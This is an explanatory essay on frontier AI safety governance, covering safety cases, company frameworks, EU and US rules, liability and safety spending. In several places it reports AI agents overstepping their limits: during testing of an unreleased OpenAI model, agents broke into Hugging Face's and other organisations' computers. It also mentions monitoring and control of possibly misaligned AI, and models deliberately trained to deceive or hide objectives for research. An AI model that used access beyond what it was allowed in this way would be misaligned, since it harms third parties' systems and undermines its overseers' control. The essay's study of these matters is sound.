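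A safety case can also be well organized but wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. He proposed the switch to risk cases that Clymer and colleagues took up. They also cite Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, who warns that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice.

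Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. The practitioners' opinion is weak support, because people who write safety cases for a living are likely to think well of them. A better reason to want a safety case is that critics can see which step of a written argument to attack. In the example of the weapon, the reviewer could object to the comparison with trained biologists only because the developer had stated it.

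The science is also immature. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan wrote in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about safety cases for frontier AI was still in its early stages. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration because, it says, new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

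One response is to require the best documentation possible now and improve it over time, but a company may then go ahead with a document that everyone agrees falls short of a safety case. The stricter response is that a developer who cannot write a convincing case should not train the model. Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, complained that OpenAI's default was that its training must happen and that it would try to minimise incidents. He thought the company should have to guarantee that its training would not interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so was the company's problem.

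### Company frameworks and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Before safety cases, the companies' main public commitments were in their safety frameworks. A framework is a policy for all of a company's frontier models. It sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what the company will do if it finds them. A safety case covers one system and must also justify the framework, for example by explaining why a model below the policy's danger threshold is safe enough to release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the leading companies' policies included conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were insufficient.

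Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging not to train or release models beyond certain levels of danger unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

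The main argument for the change is competition. A pledge that the company would break under pressure is also worth little, and regular reports at least give outsiders something to examine. The argument against it is that companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. The old pledge also had a clear test, which was whether the safeguards were in place. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic has a significant lead.

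Anthropic delayed its next model later that year, though no pledge obliged it to. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and that Amodei denied that any security incident had caused it. The delay is evidence that the company takes the danger seriously, but Anthropic decided for itself when to pause and for how long. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, whose existing rules it considered outdated.

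### What governments require

The European Union places the heaviest legal duties on developers. Its AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models as carrying "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

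Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta declined to sign. A signatory may release a model only if it first judges the risks acceptable. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement and states when that judgement would no longer hold. This comes close to a safety case, but the company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk and does not need to wait for approval. The Commission can later demand information, test the model itself, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw the model.

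California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

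SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its own framework, but sets no limit on risk. The company can weaken those promises if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company that removes a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, can therefore still comply with the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The final law dropped an earlier version's ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits, so the state no longer has to rely mainly on a company to report how well it follows its own framework, as it does under laws that only require disclosure. But even if a good auditor confirms that a company kept its promises, this does not show that the promises were strict enough.

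The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. According to PPC Land, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

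At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The signatories agreed deadlines in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and adopt minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have independent board committees meet by the January deadline to review whether they are keeping to the accord. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the signatories stressed the need to develop standards for the audits. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has agreed what a company must do to pass.

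| Rule, as of early December 2026 | Disclose | Assess risk | Reduce risk | Get approval before release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice (in force) | Yes, largely to the regulator | Yes | Yes, to a level the company must justify | No | The Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Yes, to the public and the state | Yes | As the company's own framework promises | No | The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services |
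| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | As the company's own framework promises | No | An office in the state's financial regulator and the attorney general |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Plans for internal controls | Through internal monitoring | Through internal controls | No | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board |

These rules also fit the incidents of 2026 poorly. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The risk processes it describes cover released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and a duty that begins at release comes too late to prevent damage during testing.

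### Liability as another way to place the burden

Courts can put pressure on developers without approving anything in advance. If an AI agent damages someone's computers, the owner can sue. Under ordinary negligence law, she has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage, even though she usually can't see what happened inside the company. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness. The company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

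Amodei's proposals for legislation, published on 30 November, would keep liability alongside new safety rules. InfoCom reports that a company could owe damages even if it had followed all the rules. If following the rules protected a company from lawsuits, it would have less reason to do more than they require.

Liability works badly for the largest harms because the developer can't pay for all the damage. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has $100 billion to pay with. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $100 million, so a company that looked only at its own costs would spend far too little on prevention. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference with other people's systems from accidents in training if OpenAI could pay for the damage and did so, but he considers unlimited damage very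 different.

A court can also order a company to stop before it does harm. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. His motion relied on OpenAI's warnings that its technology could threaten human survival. OpenAI would need that approval only if he persuaded the court to grant the order, and Mowshowitz was unsure whether the case had merit.

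### How far developers now carry the burden

The European and Californian laws mainly impose a burden of production, meaning that developers must supply evidence and risk a fine if they withhold it or mislead the authorities. The European rules also require a company to justify its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. But none of the rules compared above requires a developer to convince a public authority before releasing a model, so a release can go ahead even if the evidence is inconclusive.

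OpenAI's internal procedure is stricter in this respect because it puts the burden of persuasion on the people who want to proceed. Any one of several reviewers can stop a training run if the case doesn't convince them. However, OpenAI wrote this rule and can change it, as Anthropic changed its pledge to pause.

The companies now ask for binding rules. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that developers prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That would place a real burden of proof on developers, but Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce it. Amodei's outline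 is more specific about enforcement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes risk assessments before training and government power to block models deemed unsafe.

Three proposals in Congress would give the government such a power, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the administration's voluntary review has more force in practice than on paper. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies, require models to meet government safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against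 third parties. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of these had become law by early December 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that American legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at once, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but the government would have to find the danger before using them.

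## Why developers should do and pay for safety work

None of the laws described so far requires a company to spend a minimum amount on making its models safe, so how much safety work a developer owes is still mainly a moral question.

"Developers are responsible for safety" can mean that they must pay for safety work, carry it out, or judge whether it has succeeded. These duties can fall to different parties. For example, a chemical company might pay a contractor to clean up a river while a public laboratory tests the water. *Affirmative safety* notes that governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 recognised that frontier developers have a responsibility to ensure the safety of their systems. A developer could accept that responsibility and still deny that it has all three duties.

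### Why developers should pay

One argument for making developers pay comes from environmental policy. In 1972 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the "polluter pays" principle, which is that polluters should bear the cost of preventing and controlling their pollution. Economists justify it with the idea of an externality, an effect on other people that whoever causes it has no financial reason to consider.

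Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $30 million and prevents an expected $80 million of harm. Only $10 million of that harm would have fallen on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. The measure makes society $50 million better off but leaves the company $20 million worse off, so a company that considered only its own finances would skip it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) fear that this will happen on a large scale. Without regulation, they write, companies may cut corners to get ahead, keep the rewards and leave society to deal with the consequences.

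The polluter-pays principle covers preventing harm as well as paying for harm already done, so it applies to AI developers even though advanced AI may never cause a disaster. The owner of a corroded chemical tank, for example, has to pay to repair it before it leaks, even if it might have held for another ten years.

A better objection is that developers are not the only cause of the danger. Criminals misuse models, chip makers supply the hardware, and governments decline to regulate. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is more to blame than the company that made it. But blame need not determine who pays for prevention. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should often bear their cost. A developer can correct a fault once for millions of users, while each potential victim would have to guard against it separately.

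Developers also gain from the activity that creates the risk. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, according to KTVU. These gains may not amount to profit, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion. But a developer that loses money still has a duty to make its systems safe, just as a factory that loses money still has no right to dump its waste in the river. The share sale matters mainly because it makes it hard for Anthropic to claim that it can't afford safety work.

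Other people gain from AI too, which is a reason for taxpayers to contribute, especially to research that helps everyone. If one company discovers how to detect deception in AI models and publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free, so each company has an incentive to wait for another to pay. Governments often fund basic science to solve this problem. The case for taxpayers paying to repair a fault in one company's product is weaker.

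### Who is able to do the work

The duty to carry out safety work depends more on ability. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that frontier companies are in a unique position to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power. Some safety work is also part of running the company. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. A university could advise on this work but could not do it without control of Anthropic's systems.

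This argument is weaker when only a company's staff can study its model because the company keeps it closed. The company could give outsiders access instead. So a developer's ability to do safety work supports a duty either to do it or to let others do it. The developer has a duty to do all of it itself only when sharing access would be dangerous or impractical.

Much safety research doesn't need the newest models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that academics may be particularly well suited to interpretability, because they can improve its methods on smaller models and publish the results. OpenAI itself says that companies have no advantage over independent teams in many kinds of useful research.

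### How much companies should spend, and how much they do

In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that companies can't solve safety problems just by training bigger models with more computing power, as they can with many capability problems.

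The authors based the figure of one-third on a judgement about priorities, not on an estimate of what the research would cost. A reader who agrees that companies spend too little could reasonably prefer a fifth or a half. A fixed share also doesn't guarantee quality, since a company could spend it on research that would barely reduce the risk.

In November 2026, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposed that companies commit a growing share of their computing power to safety as models become more capable. The share would reach 25% by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the proposal's benchmark incident, scored 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of capital costs.

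The threshold of 205 fits a comparison between Chernobyl and the worst AI attack so far. The proposal puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the AI attack, arguably a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. Chernobyl was therefore roughly 120 to 230 times as costly, which is about seven or eight doublings. If danger doubles with every five points on the index, AI would reach Chernobyl's level at around 205 points. ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear comparison suggests that a dangerous industry can devote a quarter of its costs to safety, but it can't show that a quarter is enough for AI.

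It is hard to find out how much companies actually spend on safety. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies has a category for research and development computing, but none for safety. The most informative figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%.

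Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work. Still, the figures cover only one week and come from Anthropic itself. They also measure computing power, not total spending, and a safety researcher who studies a small model may earn a high salary but use few chips.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. If 6% of that had gone to safety, it would have been about $250 million, while a third would have been almost $1.4 billion. This comparison is rough, because the 6% and the $4.1 billion come from different years and may not cover quite the same activities, but those differences don't easily explain such a large gap. Anthropic could count a good deal of dual-purpose research as safety work and still fall well short of a third.

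Staff numbers also suggest that safety gets a small share. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her estimate was rough and predates Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work that autumn.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to OpenAI, the monitoring it introduced after the break-in at Hugging Face adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This does not mean that OpenAI spends 20% of its computing power on safety. If the monitoring covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add only about 5% to the total cost.

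OpenAI has also promised more than it delivered. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that the company repeatedly declined requests from the team for computing power and that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still published research, but outsiders had no way to check whether it was getting the promised share.

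In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to check such claims. Each company would log how many GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour) each computing task uses, along with details such as the user and the model. It would then separate capabilities work from everything else and publish the totals for auditors to verify. Dean and Larsen think a company under pressure could cheat a basic version of this system, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Their scheme is mainly meant to verify a slowdown, but a similar log could show how much computing power goes to safety if people agreed which tasks count as safety work.

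### Where the computing power would come from

A company that gives more of its computing power to safety has to take it from something else, such as capabilities research or serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares these sources in a mathematical model of a single company, which divides its chips among the three uses during a "takeoff", a dangerous period in which AI advances rapidly. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from then on, so work done early in the period protects people for longer.

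In one version of the model, the company cuts its services to customers by 11.5% over the whole period, mostly early on. That brings it within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule the paper tested, which could also cut capabilities research. On these assumptions, a company could get most of the available benefit by cutting services to customers, without slowing its capabilities research.

The model's result depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that a service is worth the same to customers at every date and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If AI remains dangerous afterwards, or customers badly need the service early on, putting most of the cost on customers at the start looks less attractive.

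The model also assumes that progress in safety depends on the share of computing power it receives, not the total amount. This assumption matters because companies' computing power is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is increasing fourfold each year. If its computing power for research grew at the same rate, a constant 6% share would provide four times as much for safety after a year, but capabilities research would grow just as quickly. The share matters more than the total if each new model creates new problems, while the reverse is true if there is a fixed problem to solve.

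Charging customers for safety work is consistent with the polluter-pays principle. A steel company that installs filters may raise its prices, so its customers pay closer to the full cost of the steel. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for its new monitoring, so the company bears the cost at first. But chips that run the monitoring can't also serve customers, who may therefore get slower service or less of it.

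### Why not leave everything to the companies

Even if developers must pay for safety work and do much of it, letting them run all of it has a drawback. A company has reasons to prefer research that improves its products, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to put less effort into techniques that may take years to work. They also point out that making AI agents less inclined to seek power could make them worse at carrying out long plans, which is much of what customers want them for.

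Companies may also keep useful results to themselves, because publishing them could help a competitor. Some secrecy protects the public, for example when publishing a defence would show attackers how to get round it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a result for safety or for profit.

This problem arose in November 2026, when METR published a review of how fast Anthropic was developing its models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data and staff interviews but removed a good deal from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Even if both reasons are genuine, Anthropic decided what the public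 could see, although METR was free to reach its own conclusions.

Companies would also judge their own work, which is as much a problem here as with safety cases. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying an outside firm only partly solves this, because a firm that wants more business has a reason to make its tests easy too. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times in October that the voluntary White House accord was "no substitute for hard law". In the same article, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work.

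Despite these problems, a developer still has a duty to pay for safety work and to do the work that only it can do. The problems are reasons to let other people help decide which work gets funded, to publish results when this is safe, and to have someone independent of the company judge the outcome. The developer must still supply the evidence, because it bears the burden of proof.

### Which problems the companies study

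Delaney and colleagues counted companies' published papers to test how far the companies choose convenient problems. They searched the companies' websites and a large online collection of research papers for work that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept the 80 papers about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse, and sorted them into 11 areas drawn from earlier research plans and conversations with experts. If a paper belonged in several areas, they chose the best fit.

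| Area of research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Working out what happens inside models | 19 | 24% |
| Good behaviour in unusual situations and under attack | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 9 | 11% |
| Measuring and reducing the tendency to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
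| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and most of these areas have a commercial use. Interpretability is a partial exception because customers see little of it. It may still help a company design better models and recruit researchers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that its prominence may be due more to Anthropic's history and values than to profit, since Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers.

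The researchers then asked whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They picked out three areas that had few or no papers and in which they did not expect the companies' incentives to improve much:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** are AI models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, so that they can study the fault and test ways of correcting it.
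- **Multi-agent safety** deals with dangers that arise when several AI systems interact.
- **Safety by design** means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs that they will behave in certain ways.

In a later article, Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, said that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps.

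The counts cover only published research, and a company might work on an area for years and keep the results secret. They also give a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery. A low count does not prove that an area deserves more money, because researchers may have good reasons to think it unpromising, which the mapping did not examine.

Delaney and colleagues' prediction that companies would neglect work on model organisms has not held up especially well. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of colleagues try to discover it. A company that sells AI agents may have found a commercial reason to learn how to detect dishonest ones.

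A later count, which runs to 2025, covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model sorted them by title into safety, capabilities and other work. Such a count can show how much companies publish about safety, but not whether multi-agent safety or safety by design is still neglected. Comparisons between the companies are also unreliable, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose which blog posts to put on their websites, while DeepMind's index lists papers more broadly.

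### When outside money replaces company money

When companies neglect some kinds of safety work, a charity that pays for more will often achieve little, according to an argument from September 2026. Companies have commercial reasons to make their models safe, such as protecting their brand and avoiding lawsuits, so they will spend on safety until another dollar there benefits them no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity pays for work that a company was going to do anyway, the company can cut its own spending on that work and use the money elsewhere.

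Suppose a charity spends $10 million on methods to stop AI agents from taking harmful actions. The companies can use the results, so they cut their own spending on the problem by $8 million. Total safety work then grows by

$10 million − $8 million = $2 million.

The charity has paid $5 for each extra dollar of safety work. If the companies spent the $8 million they saved on capabilities work, the gift has added four times as much to capabilities work as to safety work.

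The calculation so far assumes that every dollar of safety work is equally useful. If the charity's researchers achieve 50% more per dollar than the companies' researchers, its $10 million is equivalent to $15 million of company spending, and the net gain after the $8 million cut is $7 million. But if the charity's researchers achieve 30% less per dollar because they lack access to the best models, its $10 million is equivalent to only $7 million, and safety work falls by the equivalent of $1 million.

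The Hugging Face break-in made this problem more pressing, because it gave companies stronger reasons to pay for some safety work themselves. Suppose that before the break-in they would have spent only $1 million on the agent problem. They could then have cut no more than $1 million in response to the charity's $10 million gift, so the gift would have added at least $9 million. If they would now spend $8 million and cut all of it, the same gift adds only $2 million. OpenAI's behaviour fits this account. It accepted the 20% cost of monitoring after the break-in, and in August Altman, quoted by thezvi, said it was "a good time to slow down".

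Nobody has measured how much companies cut their spending when outsiders pay, so the $8 million is only an illustration. Companies may not adjust their budgets so precisely, and some managers care about safety for its own sake. A company might spend more after an outside discovery because it has a promising method to develop. If a company has the money but can't find enough good safety researchers, paying outside researchers could add to the total without causing the company to cut its own spending.

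The argument is weakest where companies would have spent nothing. If a charity gives $10 million to multi-agent safety and no company planned to study it, companies have no spending to cut, so the whole $10 million is extra. Donors could therefore reasonably start looking in the neglected areas in the 2024 mapping, although they would need to find out what companies are doing in private.

Donors also have to consider what companies will do later. The mapping, which runs to July 2024, includes no papers from the three companies on how to control an AI that may be misaligned, although people outside the companies were already exploring the idea. By 2026 OpenAI was relying heavily on such controls. Companies may now take up multi-agent safety too, after agents broke into Hugging Face. But outside money can still be useful in an area that companies enter later. If it produces a method three years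 before they would have started, that method may be ready when they need it.

Companies can't replace independent checks with their own, however much they spend. If a company runs a second test, the public still can't tell whether the company graded the first one fairly. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists may need to support safety tests even if companies already fund many of them.

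The substitution argument also favours work that few companies have a commercial reason to do, such as ambitious alignment research or methods for checking that countries keep to an AI treaty. It favours campaigning for regulation too, although companies could respond by spending more on lobbying. Defenders of campaigning reply that the extra lobbying would at least cost the companies money, and that the public distrusts these companies. A further and more controversial step in the argument is that safety work hides warning signs.

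Developers still have a duty to pay for safety work. If companies already fund the safety work that helps their business, the duty matters most for work that doesn't help it. Requiring a company to spend a third of its research budget on safety would not guarantee that this work gets done, because the company could spend all of that money on making its chatbot more polite. One remedy is for the company to provide the money and let someone else choose the research.

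### Company money for independent research

OpenAI has done this on a modest scale. It gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute set up. That is roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert help. They draw on fields including cryptography, economics and cognitive science.

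OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process. The institute had already collected proposals and had experts review them, and the grant lets it fund more of them in the current round. This largely addresses the worry that companies will choose only problems that suit their products. The grant also helps with work that may take years. OpenAI says independent research could be especially important if today's main methods stop working.

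A grant like this can't replace the work that only the company can do on its own models. It is also small by industry standards. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $7.5 million about every hour and forty minutes. OpenAI can also decline to give again, so researchers who depend on its support may hesitate to criticise it, even if it has no vote on their projects.

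Anthropic has promised far more money for public purposes, though not specifically for safety research. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the company was valued at nearly $1 trillion earlier that year, which would make the stake worth almost $50 billion. The only example Anthropic gave of the fund's focus was AI's effect on jobs, and it has separately committed $200 million to research on AI's economic effects.

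The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wholly own the fund. Its board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to announce. When it announced the fund, Anthropic had not said who would choose the recipients. Even a small part of this money could pay for a lot of independent safety research, but the researchers would be applying to a fund owned by a company whose models they study.

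## The case for doing safety work inside a company

Independent researchers can discover how to make a model safer, but somebody at the company that owns the model has to apply the discovery. People who take safety jobs at frontier companies often give this as one of their reasons. Their full argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI companies will build very powerful systems whether or not this person joins one.
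2. Some safety work is possible only with a company's models, computing power and staff, or goes much better with them.
3. Safety research makes a company's systems safer only if somebody inside the company applies it.
4. This person would do more good than harm by working there.

If all four are true, she has a good reason to take the job, though she may have a better reason to take another. The argument also supports some jobs more than others. If a university can develop a method but only employees can install it, the company needs engineers more than it needs researchers.

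### Would the companies go ahead anyway?

Holden Karnofsky thinks they would. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and joined Anthropic in 2025 to advise it on preparing for the dangers of more advanced AI. He is married to Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company, so he has a big financial stake in its success. He acknowledges that he isn't neutral, and says this made it easier to join because nobody would have seen him as independent at a non-profit either.

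In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky imagines that everyone who shares his fears about AI leaves the industry. He expects progress would slow slightly, because some talented people would stop making models more capable. But developers who worry less would get the investment and much of the talent, and he thinks the world would be worse off overall.

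Many critics see the race as a prisoner's dilemma: every developer would like all of them to slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. If that is right, anyone who joins the race helps to keep it going. Karnofsky rejects this view because he thinks too many developers don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the danger, and others may accept it for a chance to win.

Karnofsky's interviewer suggested that the critics' picture was more accurate between 2019 and 2021, when there were fewer developers and the leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more worried than most. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a mass withdrawal ten years ago would have slowed AI more than one today, but he doubted that anyone would have used the extra time well. People who worried about AI founded those companies, so if one person's refusal now makes no difference, that is partly because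 of what those founders decided to do.

Karnofsky also said he would look foolish if the other leaders secretly wanted to slow down. In autumn 2026 OpenAI halted training and its leaders proposed limits on superintelligence, which makes his view that rivals want to press ahead less convincing. However, OpenAI did this after its agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and the people Karnofsky had named as unlikely to want a slowdown were Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and AI developers in China.

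Joe Rogero always answers no when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier company. He considers it self-defeating to dismiss a worldwide halt as impossible, and points out that many policymakers are privately worried and that a crisis can change policy quickly. But the argument for joining requires only that the candidate's refusal would not bring about a halt, which can be true even if a halt is possible. Rogero's point is more useful as a reason to compare the company job with a policy job, where the candidate might make a halt more likely.

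### What inside access adds

Karnofsky describes three ways a company with some of the strongest models can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can attract good staff by being responsible, which may force its rivals to become more responsible too. It can also tell the world how the most capable models behave in tests and when customers use them.

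Karnofsky's example of a measure that rivals could copy is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder for users to trick a model into breaking its rules. Anthropic first had to get the method to work and then make it cheap. He compares such research to solar power, which needed subsidies until years of development made it competitive.

Outsiders with enough money and a good model to practise on could do some of this research. Three pieces of work from 2025 and 2026 show that projects differ in how much they need a company's own models.

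In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and three found it. The team that failed was the only one that had to rely on questioning the model as a customer would. Closer access clearly helped, but a company can give outsiders that kind of access to a model it has built for an experiment. Researchers, including some from Anthropic, later built a similar model from Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can now attempt much the same exercise without Anthropic's models.

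Anthropic's October 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage their users' work depended on insiders, because judging that risk requires knowing how employees use the models and which safeguards would catch a model that misbehaved. METR could review Anthropic's reasoning, but would have struggled to write the report without the company's information.

The 2026 investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face concerned a model that OpenAI had not released, and even the outsiders who took part had only limited access. Nobody could have repeated their work with a public model, because they were investigating what OpenAI's own agents had done.

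Inside access therefore matters most for questions about one company's systems, and much less for general methods. Even for company-specific questions, insiders would lose part of their advantage if companies gave more outsiders access.

Rogero accepts that companies have done landmark research, including a significant share of the world's work on interpretability. But he objects that they put far more effort into making AI more powerful, and that they will use safety research for this purpose whenever they can. He doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much. He also warns that employees who discover something important may be under contract not to share it outside the company. This is a problem for Karnofsky's hope that rivals will copy good safety measures, since they can't copy what a company keeps secret.

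Some people want a company job mainly for the practical experience. Rogero used to find this reason convincing, until a colleague pointed out how hard it is to get hired. He argues that anyone good enough to get a research job at a frontier company can probably already do high-quality research elsewhere. He adds that the companies are poor places to learn because they have high staff turnover and offer little direct mentoring.

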